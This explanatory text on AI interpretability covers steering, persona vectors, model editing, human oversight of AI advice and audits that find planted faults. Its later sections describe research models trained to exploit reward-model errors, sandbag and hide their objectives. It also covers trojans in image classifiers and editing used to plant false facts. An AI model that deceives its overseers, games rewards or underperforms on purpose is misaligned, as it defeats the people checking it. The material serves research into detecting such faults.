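Whether a term needs fixing depends on what the model is for. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a 2022 talk, Caruana says the unedited model is good for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer only needs to predict outcomes under the usual care, where the asthma pattern holds.

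### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Caruana and colleagues compared their models with opaque ones on the pneumonia records and on a much larger dataset, used to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The scores below are the chance that a model ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
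|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (readable) | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model (readable) | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs (readable) | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate on the first task and practically tied for most accurate on the second. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that such results are common when the columns of the data already mean something, such as age or income. Its example from criminal justice is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. A list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicted rearrest equally well. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, and if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73%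 of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Readable models can end up more accurate, because people can use them to find and correct problems in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and retraining.

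The main reply is that the data for many tasks doesn't come in meaningful columns. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved image recognition, but maintains that developers can build some interpretability into those models too. Even with medical records, a simple model can perform much worse. On another pneumonia dataset in the 1990s, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, though the newer additive models might have narrowed that gap.

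Rudin's argument is strong for credit scoring. A bank should at least build a good additive model before accepting an opaque one, whether or not a regulator requires it. The argument is much less useful for the bank's chatbot, which has to read and write free text. If the chatbot misbehaves, the developer can't correct it by redrawing a graph, as they could with an additive model.

### How steering works

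Steering is the simplest way to intervene inside a language model. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then agrees that it was probably just stress when the patient objects. This habit of telling people what they want to hear is known as sycophancy. To reduce it, a developer can:

1. Write pairs of texts. One text in each pair shows the wanted behaviour, keeping to an honest assessment under pressure, and the other shows the assistant changing its answer to please the user.
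2. Run every text through the model and record the activations at one layer, at the end of the text.
3. Average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is the steering vector.
4. Add a multiple of this vector to the same layer's activations at every step while the model writes its answer.

In symbols, where *h* is the activation and *α* sets the strength:

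*v* = average *h* (wanted) − average *h* (unwanted)

new *h* = *h* + *αv*

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If the average activation is (4, 1) for the honest texts and (1, 1) for the other group, the vector is the difference, (3, 0). At a strength of 0.5, the developer adds (1.5, 0), so an activation of (2, 5) becomes (3.5, 5). Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the vector includes every average difference between the two groups of texts. If the honest texts were also longer or ruder, steering might make the chatbot long-winded or rude.

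According to a survey by Barez and colleagues, steering can reduce sycophancy and block some jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards). But steering vectors made from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks, so they recommend using steering alongside other methods.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A developer who wants a less sycophantic chatbot could also just instruct it to stand by its advice. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with such instructions and with fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the wanted behaviour. Each method had to make two small Gemma models bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to unrelated requests. The comparison covered 500 concepts.

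Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (*c*), addressed the request (*r*) and read fluently (*f*). The overall score was their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*r* + 1/*f*)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero, so a method can't score well by mentioning bridges throughout the answer while ignoring the question. Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods could detect whether a text contained the concept, again on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

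| Method | Detection | Steering, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters (LoRA) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| A direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder direction | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Probe direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting gave the best control, and its lead was larger on the larger model. The probe's direction was almost the best at detecting a concept but among the worst at producing it, so a developer who can read a concept accurately from a model's activations can't necessarily control the concept by changing those activations. Stronger steering also consistently made the answers less relevant to the request.

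Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later improved steering's results by using labelled posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to help choose sparse autoencoder directions, and by tuning the strength of each direction separately. On several topics, these directions did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. They suggest that the comparison with prompting may be unfair to steering because developers train these models to follow instructions. They also describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for research than for products.

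In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained their interventions to imitate the effect of a prompt, with a strength that varies from one activation to the next. When they intervened at every layer, their best version beat prompting on all three models in one test and on three of four in another. Other versions did not consistently beat prompting.

These tests measure little of the damage to the model's other behaviour. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured it much more broadly, comparing 23 methods on effects ranging from mathematical ability to social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method made the model express the target concept more strongly than prompting did, but with more side effects. No method of steering activations beat prompting on the target concept without doing more damage overall.

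Steering also reduced relevance more in other languages than in English. With the simple difference between averages, the smaller model expressed the concept about as strongly in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English. But relevance fell by 0.61 points out of 2 in those languages, compared with 0.27 in English. With prompting, it fell by 0.20 and 0.11 respectively. A developer who tested a steered chatbot only in English would have underestimated the loss of relevance for customers using the other languages.

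These tests miss some weaknesses of prompting because nobody was trying to defeat the instruction. Barez and colleagues report that models can lose track of instructions in long conversations and that attackers can bypass them. Fine-tuning for safety can be fragile too, since it often suppresses a capability without removing it, and later training on an unrelated task may bring it back. Keeping dangerous material out of the original training data can last longer. In one study that Barez and colleagues cite, models trained this way resisted 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on text about biological threats. But the developer has to pay for a new training run and know beforehand what to leave out.

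Developers can adjust the strength of steering continuously, which they can't do with a written instruction. For an ordinary change to a chatbot's manner, though, the evidence favours trying a well-written prompt first.

### Forecasting the side effects

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested 67 behaviours on three open models. Similarity between the directions of steering vectors explained at most 23% of how much steering one behaviour affected another. A developer therefore cannot rule out side effects by checking that a steering vector points in a different direction from the vectors for other behaviours. Steering towards behaviour A could also increase B, while steering towards B reduced A.

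The same study developed a method that, before anyone uses the vector, ranks its likely side effects and predicts whether each behaviour will increase or decrease. This could help a developer decide what to test first, but the method covers only behaviours that someone has already listed.

### Preventing a trait during training

In 2025 Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy or hallucination (making things up). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains that an automated process can produce a persona vector from only a written description of the trait. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations on responses with the trait and on responses without it.

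Developers can subtract a persona vector while the model is running, as in ordinary steering. They can also prevent the trait by adding the vector during fine-tuning. Suppose the training examples contain many flattering answers. Training would normally adjust the model's parameters until it flattered people too. If the added vector already pushes the model towards flattery, training changes the parameters less. The developer then removes the vector before release, and the model should flatter people less than it would have after ordinary fine-tuning.

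Chen and Arditi, who helped develop persona vectors, recommended this preventative method because it preserved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked what else the method changed. They fine-tuned three open models on data designed to produce sycophancy or hallucination, adding the vector at strengths from 0 to 3. Without the vector, the models showed the trait at rates of 89% to 100%.

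Prevention was only partial. At the highest strength, sycophancy fell to 28% on a Llama model but stayed at 60% and 76% on two Qwen models. Hallucination stayed at 70% or more on all three at that strength. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of strengths, so a developer checking only general ability would have seen no problem.

The hallucination vector changed the models' compliance with harmful requests much more than it changed hallucination, its target. On the Llama model, it left hallucination at 95% but cut the success rate of attacks in HarmBench, a standard safety test, from 61% to 22%. On the larger Qwen model, the attack success rate fell from 91% to 6%. These drops made the models safer, but they were unintended. They may have occurred partly because the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and the vector counteracted this.

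The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and some were in the wrong direction. The success rate of HarmBench attacks on Llama rose from 8% to 12%. The larger Qwen model improved on one safety test, but on another it complied with 59% of unsafe requests, up from 42%. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise. The Qwen results still give developers good reason to use several safety tests, because either test alone would have been misleading.

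### Erasing a concept and editing a fact

Steering a model while it runs does not change its parameters, so anyone who runs the model without the steering vector gets the original behaviour. Developers who publish a model's parameters therefore need to build changes in behaviour into the parameters themselves.

PISCES erases concepts from a model, using a sparse autoencoder to find what to change. To remove knowledge of bomb-making, for example, a developer first finds the autoencoder directions that are active on that subject, such as one for the chemicals in explosives. Some of the model's layers build their output by adding together fixed vectors stored in the parameters, and the developer looks for stored vectors that contain the unwanted directions. PISCES rewrites each of these vectors as a sum of autoencoder directions, makes the strengths of the unwanted ones negative, and puts the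 result back into the model. Barez and colleagues report that this reduced accuracy on the target concept to near chance while preserving general abilities, and was more precise than earlier methods. PISCES can only remove what the autoencoder has separated out, and an autoencoder may miss part of a concept.

Editing replaces a single fact. The best-known method, ROME, first looks for the fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model completing "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model normally gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%, but this falls to 0.1% when researchers add random noise to the words "The Space Needle". They then restore the original activity in a few neighbouring layers at a time, and the layers that raise the probability of "Seattle" the most are supposed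 to hold the fact.

ROME then alters one layer's matrix of parameters, *W*:

new *W* = *W* + *u*kᵀ

For an input *x*, this adds (*k* · *x*)*u* to the layer's output. ROME chooses *k* so that *k* · *x* is large when the input is about the Space Needle and small for most other inputs, and chooses *u* so that the model gives the new answer. A tester then checks whether the model gives the new answer, whether it also does so when someone rephrases the question, and whether its answers about similar subjects are unchanged.

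Early editing methods such as ROME substantially damaged models' general abilities. Barez and colleagues report that newer ones, including AlphaEdit and CrispEdit, have largely reduced this damage. They also warn that people can use precise editing to plant false information without anyone noticing.

### Whether it helps to know where a fact is stored

Hase and colleagues tested the intuitive idea that a fact should be edited where the model stores it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, had learned. For each fact, they traced where it seemed to be stored, then tried to replace it with a false one by editing different layers.

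The tracing results were almost useless for choosing which layer to edit, because some layers are good places to edit almost any fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13), yet ROME still achieved 99% of the largest possible change at that layer.

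Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. The tracing results were now somewhat related to editing success, but always choosing an early or middle layer would still have worked better than using them to pick the layer.

It is also unsafe to infer a concept's location from a successful edit. Earlier work had identified certain attention heads, components that move information between words, as the location of truthfulness. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) found that the best possible edits at those heads changed the model's answers about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. But optimised edits at 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well. The identified heads had looked special because the earlier work used a cruder kind of edit.

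*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) replies that some ways of locating a fact are better than others. Causal tracing and similar methods tend to find the components that turn a fact into an answer in a particular format. If a developer edits those, the model may still reveal the fact when asked in another format, or recover it after a little retraining. The researchers instead edited the components where the model first retrieves the fact, and these edits were more robust.

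So an explanation may do little to help an edit work at first, but it may help the edit last. Immediate success is probably enough for a developer correcting the name of a chief executive. Durability matters most when a developer is removing dangerous knowledge from a model that anyone can download, because attackers will rephrase their questions and retrain the model.

### What a developer should show

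A developer who claims to control a model through an explanation is claiming both that the change works and that the explanation correctly identified what to change. Testing the second claim requires comparing the developer's change with changes to random components, as it does for a circuit. The random changes should be as strong and as well optimised as the developer's own. If they work just as well, the bank can still use the original change, but it shouldn't rely on the explanation for the next repair.

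To show that the change works, the developer should first write down what it ought to do. For the address quirk, the engineer could predict that affected applicants will gain between 15 and 20 points and that nobody else's score will move by more than two. The engineer can then rescore last year's applicants and check the largest unexpected changes in score as well as the average change.

A chatbot needs a wider test, because nobody can list everything it might say. Suppose a developer uses a steering vector to stop the bank's chatbot giving in when customers dispute correct information about fees. The developer should measure how often it still gives in on topics that weren't used to make the vector, in long conversations and in every language the bank offers. The developer should also check that the chatbot still admits its real mistakes, because a vector meant to reduce sycophancy could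 make it stubborn. The side-effect tests should cover general ability and several kinds of safety, with the vector at the strength the bank will use.

The same tests should also cover a carefully written prompt and, where affordable, a fine-tuned version. If the prompt works as well and does less damage, the bank should use the prompt. If the developer claims to have *removed* a capability, the tests should also include rephrased questions and an attempt to bring the capability back by retraining.

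The developer has to repeat all this after retraining the model, because the vector came from the old model's activations and may do something different in the new one.

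## Helping a human overseer decide when to step in

A loan officer who reviews the credit model's recommendations sees one applicant at a time and can accept or reject each recommendation but can't change the model. The officer can err by accepting wrong recommendations (over-reliance) or rejecting right ones (under-reliance). An explanation helps the officer if it makes wrong recommendations easier to tell from right ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring directly whether explanations do this, because an explanation can help someone predict a model's answers without helping them judge whether a given answer is correct.

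### Counting both kinds of mistake

Suppose the officer reviews 100 applicants whom the model recommends approving. The model is right about 80 and wrong about 20, and a bad loan costs the bank five times as much as turning away a good customer. These numbers are illustrative.

| What the officer sees | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct decisions | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
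| No officer, so the bank approves everyone | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Recommendation only | 60 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 72 | 60 |
| Recommendation and a persuasive explanation | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76 | 88 |
| Recommendation and an explanation the officer can check | 72 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 87 | 33 |

The persuasive explanation increases correct decisions from 72 to 76, but it does so by making the officer accept more good and bad loans alike, including twice as many bad ones (16 instead of 8). If a study reported only accuracy, the explanation would look successful, even though the bank would have made more correct decisions with no officer at all. An explanation that increases acceptance of both right and wrong outputs fails as an aid to oversight, and testers can see this only by reporting the two acceptance rates separately.

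The tester also has to decide what counts as a wrong recommendation. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that two applicants can have identical files, yet one repays and the other defaults, so no officer could have told them apart. It is fairer to compare the officer's decisions with what a thorough investigation of each file would have concluded. Chatbots are harder to score because a language model's output can be partly correct (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). A tester could score each claim in an answer separately.

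### What an overseer needs besides an explanation

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can oversee a system effectively only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What it means for the loan officer | Can an explanation supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Recognising a wrong recommendation and knowing what to do about it | Partly |
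| Power to act | Being able to change the decision | No |
| Self-control | Staying alert and following through on a decision | No |
| Fitting intentions | Wanting to catch mistakes | No |

Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight. Making the system understandable helps with only one of the four conditions for oversight, knowledge, while training can help with all four. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans approved has a reason to ignore a good explanation, and one who must file a report after every rejection may stop rejecting loans.

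The conditions can also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the outcome. So a provider can't meet an oversight duty such as the one in Article 14 of the AI Act just by adding an explanation to the screen.

### Early experiments with readable models and highlighted words

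*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw how much the model added for each feature. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

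In the first two experiments, participants who could see the model's workings corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. Yet the people who saw the workings of the simplest version were the best at predicting the model's output. An explanation can therefore pass a simulatability test and still make oversight worse. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers kept people from noticing that the apartment was unusual. When they added a warning about this in the last experiment, people's estimates improved, and seeing the model's workings no longer made a significant difference.

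When an AI is much more accurate than people, any explanation that makes them trust it will improve their results. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this by using questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. Participants who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words.

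On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw the words behind its answer. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. The book reviews were a partial exception, where explanations improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were obvious to most readers.

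*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a later review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, found a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference.

The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. In one experiment in the review, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another with the same design, where the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it. If a bank installs a model because it outperforms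 loan officers, it should expect those officers to struggle to catch the model's mistakes.

### Language models and professional overseers

Language models can explain themselves in full sentences, which might make their mistakes easier to find. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review of 420 papers on generative AI, again found that people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). This time, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. But as the worked table shows, explanations can produce such a gain without improving people's judgement, if they make people accept more answers from a model that is usually right. The comparison was also exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

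The most encouraging result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which returned to LSAT questions:

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
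| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations improved both rates. The figures imply that the AI's answers were right 60% of the time, so only the people who read these explanations were more accurate than it was, and they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

Professionals also rely too much on AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%. Training in AI doesn't necessarily prevent this. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions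 contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who got error-free suggestions.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with either no AI, a diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

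Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with no explanation, but 63% to 80% of the time with the list. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80%, against 75%), which could explain part of the gain. The researchers still found a benefit from the reasoning after adjusting statistically for this, but they found no significant benefit when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists in the study.

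Some trials have found very little harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in only 12 of 5,264 assessments, or 0.2%. The rate is low partly because the AI was wrong only 120 times. The 12 switches are 10% of those 120 cases, and this percentage is the better guide to how the pathologists would cope with a less accurate system.

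### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld have a simple theory of these mixed results. They argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only if it lets them verify the answer with less effort than solving the problem themselves. Suppose a problem takes *s* seconds to solve and an answer takes *c* seconds to check, and a share *p* of answers fail the check, so that the person has to solve those problems anyway. Checking saves time if:

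*c* + *ps* < *s*

A person might take 60 seconds to solve a maze but 10 seconds to check a route proposed by an AI. If 20% of the routes are wrong and the person then has to solve the maze, the average time falls from 60 seconds to 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 seconds. The AI doesn't have to be very accurate to help. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 10% of the time but whose answers the person can check perfectly. Together they are right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time.

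Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental tasks by whether the explanations allowed this kind of check. In all five tasks where they did, people with AI outperformed both people and AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence had been enough without an explanation. But five tasks are few, and Fok and Weld classified all the tasks after the results had been published. A separate review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, which supports their finding.

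Even with a maze, an overseer can check only some of an AI's claims. A line from the entrance to the exit that crosses no walls proves that a route exists, but if the line crosses a wall, there could still be another route. To show which of three exits is nearest, the AI would have to show the shortest route to each.

Deciding when to step in is much harder with medical images. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and its explanation highlights something outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But highlighting a spot on the lung doesn't show that the spot is cancer, so the doctor still has to read the scan. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't prevent this.

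An overseer can quickly check only part of a legal answer with a citation. Suppose the bank's chatbot tells a customer that they can cancel a loan within 14 days and quotes the clause that allows it. A member of staff can find the clause in the contract and confirm that the quotation is accurate within a minute. Confirming that no other clause makes an exception for this type of loan takes longer, and the quotation doesn't show whether one exists.

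Whether an explanation is faithful to how the AI reached its answer matters less to an overseer than to an auditor. As Fok and Weld point out, a route through a maze is just as easy to check however the AI found it. A loan officer can't verify in advance that an applicant will repay, so the most useful explanation may be one that points to facts the officer can look up in the file, such as an unpaid loan.

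### Designs for better oversight, and what they cost

The most direct design is to show evidence along with the answer. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites research in which explanations generally made people rely more on answers, right or wrong, while sources they could check reduced over-reliance on wrong ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that cites medical texts. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw the model's answers and sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

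The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the model's answer. When they were right at first and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a source supported it. The study had no group without sources, so it can't show that the sources caused these mistakes, but it does show that people can check a source and still choose the wrong answer. Checking also takes time, and an overseer who skips it may trust an answer just because it has citations.

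Stating the AI's uncertainty takes less time, because the overseer only has to read a number. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, it worked about as well as adding an explanation. But in the newer LSAT experiment, showing probabilities helped people recover from wrong answers but made them reject more right ones, and overall accuracy fell slightly. *PaperTrail* reports that marking uncertain words in a language model's answer can reduce over-reliance, though it often slows people down and doesn't reliably help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Confidence scores can also become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where an overseer most needs them.

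If the overseer gives a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, the answer can't influence that judgement. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate prices before seeing the model, those who then saw its workings were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes than those who didn't. But the overseer has to do the whole task every time, so the AI saves no work.

The order may matter less to professionals. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians made diagnoses either before or after seeing an AI's opinion. In both cases, the AI then compared the two opinions and commented on where they disagreed. According to a summary of the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians were 85% accurate when the AI went first and 82% when they did, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI may have been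 less independent when it went second. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% when it went first. A bank that asks its officers to judge first should therefore hide their answers from the model.

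The overseer could also save time by concentrating on doubtful cases. Bansal and colleagues tried this by showing people evidence for the AI's answer when the AI was confident, and evidence for both its answer and the alternative when it wasn't. In the doubtful cases, people became more suspicious and agreed with the AI less often, but they didn't necessarily know the right answer, and their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

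Choosing which cases to review may be more useful than changing how the AI explains them. In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 answers it was least confident about. If a loan officer had 500 minutes for 100 similar cases, reviewing only the 50 the AI was least confident about would leave 10 minutes per case instead of five. The officer would have a better chance of catching most of the mistakes, but would miss any in the cases left out. The bank should therefore add a random sample of those cases to the officer's queue, along with some that contain planted errors, and record how many of the planted errors the officer finds.

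## Finding faults before release

The loan officer works with a model the bank already uses. An auditor who examines the model before release can still stop it from being released, and can spend weeks on it instead of minutes. The right method depends on whether anyone already suspects a particular fault. If an engineer has noticed that scores are lower for customers of one branch, the auditor can change the branch in a thousand files and run the model again. If nobody has noticed anything, the auditor doesn't know what to change and needs a method that suggests where to look.

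Explanation methods have a fairly good record of confirming suspicions. Their record of raising new ones is much weaker.

### Checking for a suspected shortcut

A shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answers in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task. The best-known early cases involve chest X-rays. In 2018 Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on images from New York's Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (*Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others. Ranking the images by source alone would have scored 0.861, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

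The researchers suspected that the network was partly recognising which hospital an image came from. They trained another network to do only that, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Feature attribution heat maps highlighted the corners of the images and the small metal markers that radiographers use to label a patient's left or right side. These markers differ between hospitals, so a network can use them to tell hospitals apart.

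In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported similar shortcuts in models meant to detect COVID-19. They also warned that testing a model at another hospital may not expose a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there too. Attribution therefore helped them find shortcuts that an accuracy test could have missed.

A heat map may not show what the model actually relies on, so the auditor should test it by pasting one hospital's marker onto another hospital's image and running the model again. If the predicted risk of pneumonia jumps, the model is using the marker.

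Attribution worked well on these images because any doctor can see that a metal marker isn't part of a lung. Credit files are harder to check this way, because an auditor who learns that a model relies on postcodes can't tell from the attribution whether it has learned something about local employment or a quirk in one branch's records. Doctors caught the asthma rule in Caruana's readable pneumonia model only because they knew enough to find it absurd.

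### Looking for faults nobody suspects

In the X-ray studies, the researchers had a good idea of what they were looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations would reveal a model's reliance on a spurious signal to someone who didn't know what the signal was. They added artificial signals to training images so that models would come to rely on them, then tested three types of method: feature attribution, concept-based explanations, and rankings of the most influential training examples.

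None of the methods was effective when the signal was unknown, and they did especially badly with signals that people can't easily see as an object, such as a blurred background. A heat map that highlights the background of a photograph doesn't show that the blur is what matters. Attribution also raised false alarms, indicating that models relied on a planted signal when they didn't. An auditor who investigates every highlighted region could spend most of their time on faults that don't exist.

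Casper, Li and colleagues ran a related test in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), planting 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears, such as a small patch in the image. The researchers tried 16 attribution methods on images that contained the triggers, and even then the methods often failed to pick the triggers out.

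Those conditions were generous, because a real auditor wouldn't have the images. Most explanation methods analyse a model's behaviour on a set of examples, so they can't reveal how it responds to something the examples don't contain. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested methods that generate new images designed to provoke a strong response from the model. These methods could produce a trigger that nobody has collected, though their success was uneven.

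### Blind audits of language models

Researchers have also made a contest of finding planted faults in language models. In a blind audit, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers know what the flaw is, so they can check whether the auditors found it.

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, the first prominent example. Developers often train a language model using a second model that scores its answers. The researchers taught their model that such scoring models wrongly give higher scores to answers with certain features, and trained it to exploit these errors. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that this raised the score. The researchers also trained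 it not to reveal that it was exploiting the errors.

Four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data found the objective. Their evidence came from sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

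This suggests that access matters a lot, but one failure by one team is weak evidence, and the comparison doesn't show how much the parameters helped and how much the training data did. The training data was also unusually helpful, because the researchers had taught the model about the scorer's preferences partly through invented documents that described them. A team that found these documents had found most of the answer. Few developers with an accidental flaw in their model will have a description of it in the training data.

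A later contest concerned sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that reading inputs and outputs was again not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

### AuditBench

Contests between people are slow, and the same auditors can't repeat one once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with a language-model agent to run thousands of audits and compare tools.

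Researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions defer to users even when they are wrong, others slightly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

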